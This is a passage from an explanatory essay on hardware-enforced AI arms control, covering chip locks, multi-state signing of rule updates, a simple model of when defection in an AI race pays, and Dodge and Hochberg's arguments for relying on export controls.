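A shorter lock reduces this cost but also gives less warning. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that costs the operator $10,000 a day from the first day of the lock, the expected cost is $45,000 for a 90-day lock and $15,000 for a 30-day lock, but the 30-day lock can give at most 30 days' warning.

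An emergency override would allow a mistake to be corrected sooner, but whoever controls it can also use it to break the commitment. If the operator can use it alone, the client must again rely on the operator's promise. In a simple agreement, requiring the client's approval solves this, because the client is the one the lock protects. Rivals would find this harder, since each might refuse to approve an urgent repair to the other's system or demand something in return.

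Aarne and Petrie work through this problem for a group of states whose chips all enforce the same rules. In their basic design, all the major states or blocs must sign each update. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, so nobody can keep using the old rules. But if the signers can't agree on the next update, every chip shuts down, and any one signer could threaten to cause this by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore allow a majority to extend the existing rules.

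After everyone has agreed to stricter rules, some states might also cheat by secretly signing an extension of the old ones and using it in their own data centres. This is easiest if one signature is enough. Chips could prove which version they are running, but a state could claim that the chips still using the old rules had been lost.

Letting owners tighten a rule at any time but loosen it only when the term ends would require the device to detect which changes loosen the rule. That is easy for a limit on computing power, where a lower number is stricter, but much harder for a new version of a mail filter. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions of the hardware could enforce general restrictions on future rules.

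### When one side breaks the lock

A more serious danger is that one state finds a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked. Aarne and Petrie conclude that major powers might be safer with verification alone. Either side could then break the rules at any time, but the other could respond as soon as it found out, without the delay that a lock causes.

They illustrate this with a simple model of a race between two states to develop AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is *d*, and the state that breaks the agreement first would win with probability *p* if there were no catastrophe, breaking the agreement doesn't pay when

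*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 74%. Fast detection helps by keeping *p* close to 50%, but a flaw that unlocks only one side's chips could push *p* above the threshold. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

The values are illustrative, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74% to 61%.

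### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should reject AI arms control altogether and use export controls to keep advanced chips and manufacturing tools from China and its allies. (A note to their article says that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing most of the argument about verification, based on a conversation with one of them.)

One of their objections is that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They are right that counting chips can't reveal what people do with them. Petrie and colleagues concede much of this, since a chip can't detect whether someone looking for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them. Baker and colleagues' methods could show which model ran and whether it had passed a required test, but that would be enough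 to verify compliance only if the agreement covers models and tests rather than intentions.

Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing when they say that computing power can't be inspected or capped, because inspectors can count chips and export controls also depend on knowing where chips go. The article describes ways around these controls. In 2024, a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, and in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted NVIDIA chips. Smuggling makes a chip inventory less reliable, but it also weakens export controls.

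Dodge and Hochberg's political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to cheat while American law forces American companies to comply. The verification proposals are designed to catch a state determined to cheat, but catching it is not enough. After the First World War, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and failed to stop it. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, such as imposing sanctions or abandoning the limits too, but do not study enforcement.

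The sceptics can also point out that much of the technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers made substantial progress. *How to Catch a GPU* shows that hidden data centres were still a problem in July 2026. A government that wanted an agreement immediately would have to rely mainly on inspections, informants and spies.

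Export controls may not last either. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in chips and manufacturing tools has a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten years is achievable only with better enforcement. Researchers could use that time to work on verification. Export controls also keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, which would make an eventual inventory easier.
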